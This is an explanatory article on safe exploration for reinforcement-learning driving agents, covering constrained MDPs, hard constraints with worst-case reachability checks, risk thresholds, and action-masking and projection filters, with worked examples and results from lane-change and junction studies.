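# Safe exploration for learned driving policies: hard constraints, risk limits and thresholds that change during training

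## Why exploration is dangerous for a driving agent and where it can be restricted

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trying actions, observing what happens and receiving a reward, a number that scores the result. Safe exploration means trying out actions while avoiding or limiting harmful outcomes. For a driving agent, the actions are steering, braking and accelerating, and the outcomes to avoid are mostly collisions. Reinforcement learning is appealing for driving partly because the agent needs no recordings of expert drivers to copy, but this means it has to find out for itself which actions are bad. Exploration is necessary for finding effective driving strategies and inherently involves unsafe behaviour, according to *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*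 (2026).

### A left turn as a decision problem

For example, a car is waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic in a country that drives on the right. Every half second, the agent chooses whether to wait or go. Researchers model such a problem as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. The state is the information that matters for the decision, which here is the position and speed of the car and of every oncoming vehicle. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state, given the current state and action. "Markov" means that this chance depends on nothing earlier. The agent does not know these probabilities and learns about them only by acting. In this example, the agent loses 1 point per second of waiting, gains 10 for completing the turn and loses 1,000 for a crash.

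The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, here one attempt at the turn. Most methods make later rewards count for less by multiplying them by increasing powers of a discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that the agent uses to pick an action in each state. The value function Q(s, a) gives the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on.

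Suppose that entering a particular gap causes a crash one time in 200. Without discounting, Q(s, go) is 0.995 × 10 − 0.005 × 1,000, or 4.95. Waiting eight seconds for an empty road and then turning yields 10 − 8 = 2, so an agent that maximises return takes the gap. With a crash penalty of 2,000, the value of going drops to −0.05 and the agent waits. Its choice changes because a programmer picked a different penalty, although the gap is equally dangerous in both cases. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, put badly specified rewards first among the pitfalls of teaching safety through the reward alone.

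### Why an untrained agent has to act badly

Before training, the agent's estimates of Q are arbitrary. If it always took the action with the higher estimate, it could crash on its first attempt, rate "go" far below "wait" from then on, and never leave the junction. It has to try actions that look inferior because its estimates may be wrong.

In epsilon-greedy exploration, the simplest method, the agent picks an action at random with probability ε, regardless of approaching traffic, and otherwise takes the action with the highest Q-value. With ε = 0.1 and two actions, one of them "go", an average of one decision in 20 is a random "go". A car that waits 20 seconds makes 40 decisions, so the chance of at least one random "go" is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87 per cent.

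More sophisticated exploration is not necessarily safer. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a research agenda by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, points out that some methods assign optimistic values to every untried action, and that following a bad plan coherently over a long stretch can do more harm than scattered random moves. At the junction, an optimistic explorer would choose the short gaps because it has tried them least.

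García and Fernández (2015) observe in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* that an agent exploring at random has to visit an undesirable state before it can label that state undesirable. Avoiding all such visits requires outside knowledge, such as a model of how cars move or advice from a teacher.

The efficiency guarantees of standard exploration methods assume that the environment is ergodic, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other, so every mistake is reversible. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) starts from the observation that most physical systems would break long before such an agent finished exploring. It proposes restricting the agent to safe policies, where a policy is safe at level δ if an agent recalled at a random moment would return to its starting state with probability at least δ. A car waiting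 behind a stop line easily meets this condition, but it may not once it is halfway across the oncoming lane. Deciding whether such a policy exists is NP-hard (in effect intractable for large problems), so the paper's algorithm enforces a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly.

They tried it on a simulated Mars rover, using real elevation data for an area of two kilometres by one. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5. Over 15,000 steps they measured how much uncertainty about the terrain it removed:

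| Safety level δ | Reduction in uncertainty (entropy of the height map) |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| No restriction | 3,214 |

The unrestricted rover soon drove into a crater and stayed there. Even under the strictest setting in the table, the rover learned more than twice as much as it did without restrictions, and under the laxest it learned eleven times as much. This result depends on failure ending the exploration. A simulated car that crashes goes back to the start of the road and tries again, so a restriction may not help it learn more in the same way.

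### Safety in training and safety afterwards

A "safe driving agent" has to meet two requirements, one on the finished policy and one on training violations, which are failures that occur while the agent is still learning. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, defines safe exploration by the second requirement, that the agent should respect safety constraints during the initial learning period as well as in normal operation. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) makes the same distinction for self-driving cars.

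Safety during training and safety after it do not imply each other. An agent can crash ten thousand times while learning and end up a careful driver. Another may never crash in training because a safeguard overrides every dangerous choice it makes, and still be dangerous without the safeguard.

A crash during training wastes some computing time in a simulator but can kill someone on a road. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* recommends doing as much exploration as possible in simulation, but says some real-world exploration will probably always be necessary because simulators do not capture complex situations perfectly. For example, simulated oncoming drivers may brake for a turning car more or less often than real drivers do. An agent might learn about danger in simulation and then explore more cautiously in the real world. Other research aims to keep real-world trials safe from the start.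 *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee et al., 2026) samples a finite set of candidate models of how the robot moves and requires the constraints to hold under all of them at once. The paper tests this method in simulation and on real robots.

### Changing the objective or changing the exploration

García and Fernández sorted the field's methods into two groups, a division that is still useful. Methods in the first group change what the agent maximises. Those in the second keep the objective and change how the agent explores, either by using outside knowledge (demonstrations or a teacher's advice) or by guiding it with a measure of risk. The groups overlap because changing an agent's objective also changes how it explores.

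The most common way of changing the objective is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). Beside the reward r it has a cost c, for example 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, and a cost limit d:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d$$

Here 𝔼 is the average over all the episodes that policy π might produce. The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected accumulated cost is at most d. Driving fits this form readily. *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations* (2025) gives collisions as its example of the outcomes to constrain, and tests such methods on recorded traffic from the Waymo and nuPlan datasets.

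García and Fernández criticized constrained objectives because the chosen threshold can easily be too lax or too strict, and because the constraint does not prevent fatal consequences in the short term. The second criticism still applies. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) write that CMDP methods, many of which use Lagrange multipliers to turn the limit into an adjustable penalty, generally do not guarantee that the constraint holds throughout learning. If the first policy is safe, their own algorithm keeps any violation during training within a margin with high probability. This margin shrinks as the agent collects more trial runs per update and as its estimates become less biased. They used the algorithm to train a humanoid robot and a small drone in simulation, but acknowledge that these experiments did not meet all the assumptions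 of the proof.

### Three strengths of restriction

*Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) describes three levels of safety that a designer can demand. The weakest is a limit on average cost.

A **hard constraint** excludes every action that the designer's check has not shown to be safe, whatever the reward. The check may reject a safe action, but it never accepts an unsafe one. Suppose a turn across the path of an oncoming car takes five seconds, and the car is 80 metres away at 50 km/h. At a steady speed, the car arrives after 5.8 seconds, which leaves enough time to turn. If its driver accelerates at 3 metres per second squared, it arrives after about 4.0 seconds. A check that allows for such acceleration has to forbid the turn, although hardly any driver would behave that way. The guarantee depends on how accurate the traffic model is, and Krasowski and colleagues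 note that designers often weaken it to "legal" safety, which does not cover unavoidable collisions caused by other road users.

A **risk threshold** permits an action if the estimated probability of failure is below a set value, say 1 per cent. A risk function estimates this probability for a state or for an action taken in it. A threshold applied to each decision can allow a much higher risk over the whole turn. If the risks are independent, a 0.1 per cent risk at each of 40 decisions gives a total risk of about 3.9 per cent.

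A **cost limit**, finally, is the constraint in the CMDP formula, and it concerns only the average over episodes.

A policy can meet the risk threshold and the cost limit and still breach the hard constraint. Suppose the threshold is 1 per cent per turn and the limit is 0.01 per turn, with a cost of 1 for each collision and no discounting. A policy that collides in 8 turns out of 1,000 has a collision risk of 0.8 per cent and an expected cost of 0.008 per turn, so it meets both. It breaches the hard constraint because in each of those eight turns the car takes an action that no sound check could have shown to be safe.

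Suppose the cost reflects severity, so that a light scrape costs 0.1. A policy that scrapes another car in 50 of 1,000 turns then has an expected cost of 0.005, half the limit, but its collision probability is five times the risk threshold. Discounting can also keep the expected cost below the limit despite frequent collisions. With γ = 0.9, a full collision at the twentieth step counts for only about 0.12, so 50 such collisions in 1,000 turns give an expected cost of about 0.006.

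A policy can also meet the threshold on failure probability while exceeding the limit on expected cost. For example, the cost might be 1 for every half second that the car is stranded in the oncoming lane. A policy that strands it there for five seconds in 5 out of 1,000 turns fails 0.5 per cent of the time, which is within the threshold, but its expected cost is 0.05 per turn, five times the limit.

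A cost limit does control the probability of failure when each failure has a cost of 1 and nothing is discounted. The expected number of failures is then at least the probability of one or more failures, so a limit of 0.01 keeps that probability at or below 1 per cent. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) prove this in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Mestres and colleagues add that a suitable choice of cost can imply a limit on probability, but that the two formulations are not equivalent.

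Wachi and colleagues also compare the algorithms' safety guarantees. Algorithms that promise safety during training typically impose a constraint at every step, whereas those that constrain an accumulated cost usually aim for safety only after learning has converged. They expect the stricter formulations to yield more safety but usually less reward, though the Mars rover is an exception. Constraints that must hold at every step are also harder to learn, because a breach counts even when chance causes it. According to *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025), designers often enforce these constraints with a separate filter outside the policy.

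### What a filter does with a forbidden action

The filter can work in several ways. With **action masking**, it removes forbidden actions before the policy chooses; at the junction, it removes "go" whenever the gap fails the test. With **action replacement**, the policy chooses from all actions and the filter replaces a forbidden choice with a safe one, so "go" becomes "wait". **Action projection** changes a forbidden action to the nearest permitted one. If the policy selects an acceleration of 2.5 metres per second squared and the highest permitted value is 1.2, the car accelerates at 1.2.

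Sometimes no action passes the test, for instance when a gap closes while the car is moving. A **fallback policy**, either programmed (brake and stop short of the oncoming lane) or learned, then takes over. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gives the example of a robot helicopter that switches to a hard-coded climb whenever it comes too close to the ground. Hard-coding works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them all in advance.

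The choice of filter affects learning because it changes which actions the agent tries. Krasowski and colleagues explain that projection concentrates trials at the edge of the permitted set, and that replacement by a fixed fallback action makes the agent try that action more often than any other. Masking keeps the agent's own exploration method but applies it to a smaller set of actions. With replacement, the designer must also decide which action to record. If the policy chose "go" and the car waited, crediting the outcome to "go" teaches the agent that going is as harmless as waiting. One remedy is to record the action the car took, and another is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the filter intervenes.

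In their experiments on balancing a pendulum and stabilising a simulated quadrotor, every version of the filter prevented all violations. Replacement performed best on average across five learning algorithms, and adding the penalty improved performance further. Both tasks are far simpler than driving in traffic, so the ranking may not hold there.

### Two opposite ways of relaxing a constraint

A designer can also change the restriction as training proceeds. The phrase "relaxing constraints over time" covers two opposite plans.

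A **loosening schedule** starts with few permitted actions or little tolerated risk and permits more as the agent learns. At the junction, the car might at first take only gaps of ten seconds, then eight, then six. Moldovan and Abbeel describe people doing this: a novice pilot of a model helicopter lifts it just off the ground and sets it down a few times before slowly starting to fly higher. The safety threshold can stay fixed while the permitted region grows, because the agent learns that more states are safe. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) presents an algorithm that does this. It begins with a set of states known to be safe and visits those at the edge of the set that could reveal more safe states. A designer who raises the tolerated risk itself needs a separate argument for why more risk has become acceptable.

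A **tightening schedule** starts training with the loosest limit and gradually lowers it to the one required in use. The car might first be allowed one collision in five turns while it learns to get across the junction at all, then face progressively stricter limits, down to one in a hundred.

The two plans rest on different assumptions about how much harm a violation does during training. Loosening suits cases where violations are serious from the first episode, as they are for a real car, but it makes learning slow. The starting set must be safe, and it must also teach the agent something about situations outside it. Practice on ten-second gaps, for example, is little use if the agent learns nothing from it about six-second ones. Tightening suits cases where early violations do little harm, as in a simulator, and relies on the agent being able to unlearn its reckless habits later. *A Review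 On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends something similar to tightening, with soft penalties during training and a hard filter once the policy is in use. It describes hard constraints as appropriate wherever a single violation would be catastrophic, and its first example is a collision in autonomous driving.

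## Hard constraints: highway lane changes with a worst-case check

Applying a hard constraint in traffic requires a check that allows for anything the other drivers might do. A research group at the Technical University of Munich has built several such checks. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction* (2020), Krasowski, Wang and Althoff trained an agent to change lanes on highways and let it try only manoeuvres that passed such a check. The agent caused no collisions in training or testing.

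The agent has to reach a goal area further down the road, sometimes in another lane. It receives 16 numbers: the distance and relative speed of up to six vehicles within 150 metres, its own speed and acceleration, and its distance from the goal lengthwise and sideways. It chooses between changing left, changing right and staying in its lane. It earns 100 points for reaching the goal and loses 100 for a collision. It also receives smaller rewards for progress towards the goal, and a penalty for driving too close to another car.

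### Computing where other cars could be

Many traffic predictors estimate each vehicle's most likely path. **Set-based prediction** instead computes every position a vehicle could occupy, under stated assumptions about physics and traffic rules. The result for each short time interval is an area of road called the vehicle's occupancy set.

Wang and Althoff explain in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Automated Vehicles via Online Reachability Analysis* how the group's software builds these sets. The software assumes that no vehicle can accelerate, brake or swerve harder than a physical limit, and that vehicles stay in lanes they are allowed to use, never reverse, and exceed the speed limit by at most 20 per cent. It also assumes that certain vehicles keep a safe distance from the agent's car. The occupancy set includes everywhere a vehicle could reach under these assumptions, and may include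 places it would never go.

The safety layer, a program that checks manoeuvres before the car carries them out, then works out where the agent's car would be. A planner turns each manoeuvre into many candidate trajectories with different durations, final speeds and sideways offsets. It discards those the car could not physically drive and picks the best of the rest. A lane change takes 2 seconds, and a plan reaches at most 2.7 seconds ahead. If the area the agent's car would cover overlaps another vehicle's occupancy set in any time interval, the manoeuvre is unsafe.

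A plan can avoid every overlap for 2.7 seconds and still end with the car moving too fast and too close to another vehicle to stop in time. The layer therefore also requires the plan to end in an **invariably safe** state, one from which the car can continue indefinitely without a collision. To check that such a continuation exists, the planner adds full braking to the end of the trajectory. The car never drives this braking segment.

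### One lane change in numbers

Suppose the agent's car is in the left lane at 30 m/s (108 km/h) and its goal is in the right lane, where another car is 60 metres ahead at 25 m/s (90 km/h). Both cars can brake at up to 11.5 m/s², the limit in the 2020 paper. For simplicity, assume the agent's car holds its speed during the lane change and there is no other traffic.

In two seconds, the agent's car covers 60 metres. The slower car would normally cover 50, but if it brakes fully from the start it covers only 50 − ½ × 11.5 × 2² = 27 metres. The rear edge of its occupancy set is then 87 metres from where the agent's car started, so the two areas do not overlap and a gap of 27 metres remains.

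The car must also be able to stop from there. Krasowski, Wang and Althoff calculate the safe distance between a following car with speed v_f and a leading car with speed v_l as

$$d_{\text{safe}}=\frac{v_f^2-v_l^2}{2a_{\max}}+v_f\,t_{\text{react}}$$

with a reaction time of 0.32 seconds. After two seconds of full braking, the leading car is down to 2 metres per second. The safe distance is (900 − 4)/23 + 30 × 0.32, or about 48.6 metres. The gap is only 27, so the check forbids the lane change. The agent would need a starting gap of about 82 metres.

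Most drivers would probably go. If neither car changed speed, they would be 50 metres apart after the manoeuvre, and the same formula asks for only 21.6 metres at 30 and 25 metres per second. The check demands more because it lets the other driver brake from the first instant while the agent's car is still changing lanes. (The real planner also tries trajectories that slow down, and one of those might pass.)

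### The mask and the fail-safe controller

The layer tests each manoeuvre in this way and gives the agent a mask, with a 1 for every verified manoeuvre and a 0 for the rest. If φ(s, a) is this 0 or 1 and π(a|s) is the probability that the policy would choose action a in state s, the masked probability is

$$\pi_m(a|s)=\varphi(s,a)\,\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\sum_{a'}\varphi(s,a')\,\pi(a'|s)}$$

Suppose the policy would change left with probability 0.5, change right with probability 0.2 and continue with probability 0.3. If the check forbids the change to the left, the probability of changing right becomes 0.4 and the probability of continuing becomes 0.6.

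When every entry is 0, a fail-safe controller takes over. This adaptive cruise control keeps the car in its lane, and its designers have proved that it can maintain a safe distance indefinitely. Krasowski, Wang and Althoff do not report how often it acted, but the later paper gives indirect evidence. When Wang and Althoff placed an agent in the starting positions of real drivers, their check found no safe plan in 17.6 per cent of cases. Some of those drivers may have been following too closely, and the check may have been stricter than necessary.

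### Results on recorded traffic

The 2020 experiment used highD, a collection of German highway traffic filmed by drones. The researchers cut 5.1 hours of it into clips of about 12.5 seconds. In each clip, they replaced one vehicle with the agent, which started in that vehicle's starting position and had to reach the vehicle's final position. They trained agents with and without the safety layer, using either a plain neural network or one with a memory of earlier states (an LSTM). They held back a fifth of the clips and tested the agents on those.

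| Agent | Collisions in test clips | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| No layer, LSTM | 1.3% | 95.0% |
| No layer, plain network | 0.8% | 97.1% |
| Layer, LSTM | 0.0% | 87.5% |
| Layer, plain network | 0.0% | 75.4% |

The layer prevented all collisions and cost between 7.5 and 21.7 percentage points of goals.

Agents with the layer also needed only about one million training steps, compared with three million for those without it. At first, the unrestricted agents changed lanes about five times per clip and the restricted ones about once. Both eventually settled at one change in every five clips, so the layer had prevented much of the weaving that agents would otherwise have had to unlearn. However, checking every manoeuvre increased the time per training step from 0.112 to 5.46 seconds, so training took 16 times as long overall, even with fewer steps.

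Krasowski, Wang and Althoff then tested each agent under the opposite condition. Agents trained without the layer but tested with it caused no collisions and reached 87 per cent of goals, as many as the better of the two agents trained with it. Agents trained with the layer but tested without it collided in 23 to 27 per cent of clips, because they had never experienced a dangerous situation and so had not learned to avoid one.

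An agent that trains only in simulation therefore does not need the layer until the car goes on the road. Using it earlier saves training steps but did not produce a better driver here.

### What the guarantee covers

**Provably safe reinforcement learning** methods give hard guarantees both during training and in use. The proof is by induction. The car starts in a state with at least one verified action, and the check verifies an action only if every state that could follow is safe and also has a verified action. The car can therefore always continue safely.

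For the lane-changing agent, this means that its car will not cause a collision if the car starts in a safe state, its sensors are accurate to within known bounds, other vehicles respect the assumed limits and rules, and the car moves and brakes as the model predicts. The guarantee does not cover reaching the goal, and it no longer holds if someone removes the layer.

It also does not cover collisions that the agent did not cause, such as a recorded car hitting the agent's car from behind. The researchers exclude these because vehicles in a recording cannot react to the agent. When Wang and Althoff ran random actions through their safety layer, 11.5 per cent of the scenarios ended in a collision caused by another vehicle. Many real drivers would have braked, so this figure does not predict the collision rate on a real road, but it shows how many collisions a claim of "no collisions caused"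 can leave out.

**Perception errors** break the guarantee because a vehicle that the sensors miss has no occupancy set. Wang and Althoff allow for errors of 0.1 metres in the car's initial position and 0.1 metres per second in its speed. In their survey of provably safe methods, Krasowski and colleagues point out that someone would also have to verify the perception system.

**Illegal driving** violates the prediction's assumption that other drivers follow traffic rules. If another driver breaks a rule, Wang and Althoff's software drops that rule from its prediction while the violation lasts. If it then finds no safe plan, the car follows its last verified plan, and when that runs out it brakes or accelerates as hard as it can. This response is sensible but has not been proven safe.

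**Wrong braking limits** can turn an approved manoeuvre into a crash. In the example above, the check would approve the lane change with a starting gap of 90 metres. Suppose the road is wet and both cars can brake at only 5 metres per second squared. The leading car brakes as the lane change begins and stops 152.5 metres from where the agent's car started. The agent's car needs 159.6 metres to stop: 60 for the lane change, 9.6 for the reaction time and 90 for braking. It hits the stationary car at about 30 km/h. Engineers can look for such errors by testing whether the model's sets contain the movements of real vehicles in recordings, but this covers only the recorded conditions.

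### Does the worst case make the car too timid?

Krasowski, Wang and Althoff acknowledge that planning for the worst case makes their agent drive more cautiously than people do, especially in dense traffic, where the occupancy sets leave little free road. Assuming that other drivers brake more gently or accelerate more slowly would shrink the sets, but the guarantee fails if the assumption is wrong. In their tests, the agent's average speeds were almost identical to those of the original drivers, but traffic in the recordings was probably light, and few clips required a lane change.

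Requiring each plan to end in an invariably safe state works better than predicting further ahead, because an occupancy set grows with every second of prediction and would eventually fill the road. With this requirement, the check can stop after a few seconds. Computing all invariably safe states is difficult, so Wang and Althoff use a smaller set, in which the car keeps a safe distance from the vehicles ahead and behind. They trim this set to a shape that is easier to compute with and keep about 92 per cent of its area. Their agent plans acceleration and steering for two seconds at a time, and the safety layer changes an unsafe plan to the closest safe one. The agent never caused a collision or left the road in training, and it learned much faster than an agent without the layer. However, the check took 473 milliseconds on average, and the car was supposed to replan every 400. Wang and Althoff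 expect faster code to help.

Wang (2022), in *Ensuring Safety of Learning-Based Motion Planners Using Control Barrier Functions*, tried to interfere less by correcting the agent's steering and acceleration only as far as necessary. A control barrier function h measures how far the car is from the edge of the safe set. For the car ahead, it is the actual distance minus the safe distance. The layer permits only actions that satisfy

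$$\dot h\ge-\gamma h$$

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and γ is a constant, by default 3 inside the safe set. A car with 10 metres to spare may use them up at 30 metres per second at most, and one with 1 metre to spare at 3. The limit tightens as the margin shrinks.

Wang tested the agents on highD and in SUMO, a traffic simulator in which other vehicles react. One version also lost reward in proportion to the size of each correction the layer made.

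| Agent | highD: goals (collisions) | SUMO: goals (collisions) |
|---|---|---|
| No layer | 83.4% (3.1%) | 88.0% (0.9%) |
| Layer | 93.2% (0%) | 68.8% (0%) |
| Layer with penalty | 88.1% (0%) | 82.4% (0%) |

In recorded traffic, the layer raised the number of goals reached. Wang suggests that this happened because the agent no longer had to learn how to stay safe. In reactive traffic, the layer lowered the share of goals reached by 19 percentage points, of which the penalty recovered about 14. The highD result therefore shows that a hard constraint does not always make a car timid, but it does not show what happens in traffic in general.

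City junctions are harder still. Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Invariably Safe Braking Sets*, trained agents on recordings from three junctions in Aachen. One check covered distances and lane changes. Another allowed the car to enter a junction only if it could clear the shared area before any other vehicle could get there. The test results, with collisions in brackets, were:

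| Junction | No checks | Lane check only | Junction check only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bendplatz | 65.9% (4.1%) | 75.8% (1.9%) | 43.3% (4.5%) | 29.9% (0%) |
| Frankenburg | 44.4% (7.2%) | 54.6% (4.6%) | 30.4% (4.9%) | 25.3% (0%) |
| Heckstraße | 75.0% (1.4%) | 71.2% (2.4%) | 51.7% (2.4%) | 28.8% (0%) |

Only the two checks together prevented every collision that the agent's car would have caused, but with both in place the agent reached fewer than half as many goals at two of the junctions. The lane check alone helped the agent reach more goals at Bendplatz and Frankenburg. Most of the excess caution comes from the junction check, which ignores signs and traffic lights, so the agent has to allow for drivers not giving way when they should. The researchers left out a fourth junction because the agent mostly stopped there. They expect that adding traffic rules to the prediction would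 help, but the guarantee would then depend on more drivers obeying more rules.

### Masking, replacement and projection compared

The 2020 lane-changer and the city agent filter actions by masking, while the agents by Wang and by Wang and Althoff use projection. Krasowski and colleagues, who found action replacement best on average in a benchmark on a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, also offer some reasons for the different choices of filter.

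The replacement filter drew a random action from the safe set, which spread the agent's exploration across that set. It intervened much less often than projection did, and agents that needed fewer interventions often earned more reward. Projection moves an action to the edge of the safe set, which tends to leave fewer safe actions at the next step, and after a few unsafe choices in a row hardly any remained. Small rounding errors could also leave the projection without a solution, so it needed a backup. Masking was simple for a short list of actions, but the method used for continuous actions worked only when the safe set was roughly a box centred in the full action range.

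Storing the corrected action in the agent's training data, instead of the action it chose, helped with projection but hurt with replacement. This is probably because a replacement can be very different from anything the policy would have chosen, and some algorithms assume that their data come from the current policy.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) describes another weakness of projection, which it calls action aliasing. Suppose the highest safe acceleration is 1.2 metres per second squared. Requests for 1.5 and for 4 both become 1.2 and earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't show the agent that 4 was much further from the safe limit. A penalty that grows with the size of the correction restores this information.

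*Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still cites the benchmark as evidence that replacement performs best. There is less evidence for driving. Krasowski and colleagues mention a study by Brosowsky and colleagues on adaptive cruise control, in which masking learned slightly faster than projection. Wang reports the opposite ranking on highD, where the projecting agent reached 93.2 per cent of goals and the masked agent from 2020 reached 85.7 per cent. But the masked agent could choose only among whole manoeuvres, while the projecting agent controlled steering and acceleration directly, so the filter may not explain the difference in results.

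The advantage of a penalty is clearer. When Wang removed the layer, the projecting agent collided in 29.3 per cent of the highD test scenarios and the masked agent from 2020 in 23 per cent. The agent that had been penalized for each correction collided in 4.3 per cent, close to the 3.1 per cent for the agent trained without any layer. With the penalty, the policy had learned to do much of what the layer had been doing.

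### A highway framework from 2026

*Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses different parts of the system for safety and efficiency. The agent can speed up, slow down, hold its speed or change lanes, and a mask provides safety by restricting these actions. A table lists which actions are allowed, depending on whether the distances to the vehicles ahead and behind, in the agent's own lane and the next, are safe.

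Efficiency comes mainly from the reward. A reward machine, a small diagram of states with rules for moving between them, tracks whether the car is keeping its lane or changing lanes, and whether its distances are safe. The agent receives a reward equal to its speed divided by a target speed in the safe states and zero in the unsafe ones, so driving faster increases the reward only when the distances are safe.

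The framework also contains 11 neural networks, each estimating Q-values for a different set of actions. One handles all four actions, four handle three each and six handle two each. If the first network picks a forbidden action, the system uses a network that lacks this action and, if necessary, a third. The replacement action therefore comes from a learned policy, which avoids an abrupt switch to a different kind of controller.

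The researchers tested the system in the driving simulator CARLA. It had no collisions during training in six tasks, and none in tests of ordinary two-lane driving, merging and exiting. A simpler method, which tries actions in order of their Q-value until one passes the check, also had no collisions in two-lane tests and earned almost as much reward. However, it took the highway exit in only 42.3 per cent of attempts, compared with 80.2 per cent for the new system.

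In two-lane tests where other vehicles forced their way into the agent's lane, the new system avoided collisions in 92.9 per cent of episodes, compared with 38 per cent for the simpler method and 38.8 per cent for the new system without the extra networks. On roads with more lanes, the new system collided in 13.4 per cent of such episodes, compared with none in normal traffic.

These collisions are to be expected, because the system's check tests current distances and does not compute where a neighbouring car might go next. If all four distances are unsafe, the car holds its speed, as the table specifies, but this has not been shown to be safe. The system therefore gives a weaker guarantee than the Munich agents, although both are described in terms of hard constraints. The test conditions were also mild for a highway. The simulator supplied the exact position of every vehicle, the agent's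 car could drive at no more than 36 km/h, and the surrounding traffic started at about 20 km/h.

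## A risk function over states: a grid world and a chemical tank

The Munich checks reject a manoeuvre if it could lead to a collision under any behaviour assumed possible for other drivers, however unlikely. A designer who wants to allow small risks has to know how large they are. *Reinforcement Learning with Bounded Risk* (Geibel, 2001) proposed that the agent learn the probability of failure separately from the reward. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (Geibel and Wysotzki, 2005) developed the method and tested it on a grid world and a simulated tank in a chemical plant. Neither is a driving task, but later driving systems train neural networks to estimate much the same probability.

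### Risk as something an agent can learn

An **error state** is an undesirable or dangerous state, such as a collision. Entering one ends the episode. The **risk** of a state x under a policy π is the probability that an agent starting in x and following π ever enters an error state.

To make this learnable, Geibel and Wysotzki give the agent a second signal, r̄, alongside the reward. It is 1 when the agent enters an error state and 0 at every other step. Since the first error state ends the episode, the signals add up to 1 if the agent fails and to 0 if it does not. The average of a quantity that can only be 0 or 1 is the probability that it is 1, so

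$$\rho^{\pi}(x)=P_\pi(\text{error state}\mid x_0=x)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{i}\bar r_i\ \Big|\ x_0=x\Big]$$

The risk function has the same form as an undiscounted value function, and the agent can learn it the same way. The risk of a state is the chance of failing at the next step plus the average risk of the states that may follow. Suppose a car edging into a junction has a 1 per cent chance of being hit in the next half second and a 20 per cent chance of reaching a position with a risk of 5 per cent, and otherwise faces no risk. Its risk is 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 2 per cent. The agent does not know these probabilities, but after each step it can move its estimate for the current state towards the signal it received plus its estimate for the next state.

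A limit ω on this risk makes the problem a CMDP in which each failure costs 1.

### What a crash penalty leaves unknown

An agent with a crash penalty in its reward learns a single value that combines danger with everything else. In the left-turn example, entering a gap with a crash risk of 0.5 per cent has a value of 4.95. Waiting 5.05 seconds and then turning with no risk has the same value, so it is impossible to infer the risk from the value alone.

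A penalty also sets a risk threshold that the designer may never have calculated. With a penalty of 1,000, the agent takes a gap rather than wait eight seconds as long as the crash risk is below 0.79 per cent. If it loses 2 points per second of waiting instead of 1, it accepts a risk of up to 1.58 per cent with the same crash penalty. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) likewise criticises hand-set penalties in driving research as hard to interpret and heavily dependent on the size of the other rewards.

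The implied thresholds can be absurdly lenient. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) calculated, for published reward functions, the crash rate above which staying still would score better than driving. Even the most cautious function scored driving higher than staying still when the policy crashed 2,000 times as often as the paper's estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the US.

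### Raising the weight on value

Geibel and Wysotzki's algorithm looks for the policy that maximises

$$V^{\pi}_{\xi}(x)=\xi\,V^{\pi}(x)-\rho^{\pi}(x)$$

where V is the ordinary value and the weight ξ is zero or more. For every state and action, the agent keeps one estimate of value and one of risk. It prefers the action with the highest ξ × value − risk, and breaks ties in favour of value.

Training starts at ξ = 0, where only risk counts. If even the resulting minimum-risk policy exceeds the threshold ω, the limit probably cannot be met. Otherwise, the algorithm raises ξ by a small step and trains from the old estimates until the policy is stable again. It repeats this until the risk in some state of interest exceeds ω. The states of interest may be all the non-error states or just the starting state.

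At the junction, with no crash penalty in the reward, the risky gap has a value of 9.95 and a risk of 0.005, while waiting eight seconds has a value of 2 and no risk. At ξ = 0, the agent waits. It switches to the gap once 9.95ξ − 0.005 exceeds 2ξ, at ξ ≈ 0.00063. The algorithm accepts the change and carries on if ω is 1 per cent, but if ω is 0.1 per cent, it stops there and the designer keeps the waiting policy.

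This is an early loosening schedule, although it changes only the weight on value and keeps the threshold fixed. Later schedules for vehicles instead widen the set of permitted actions.

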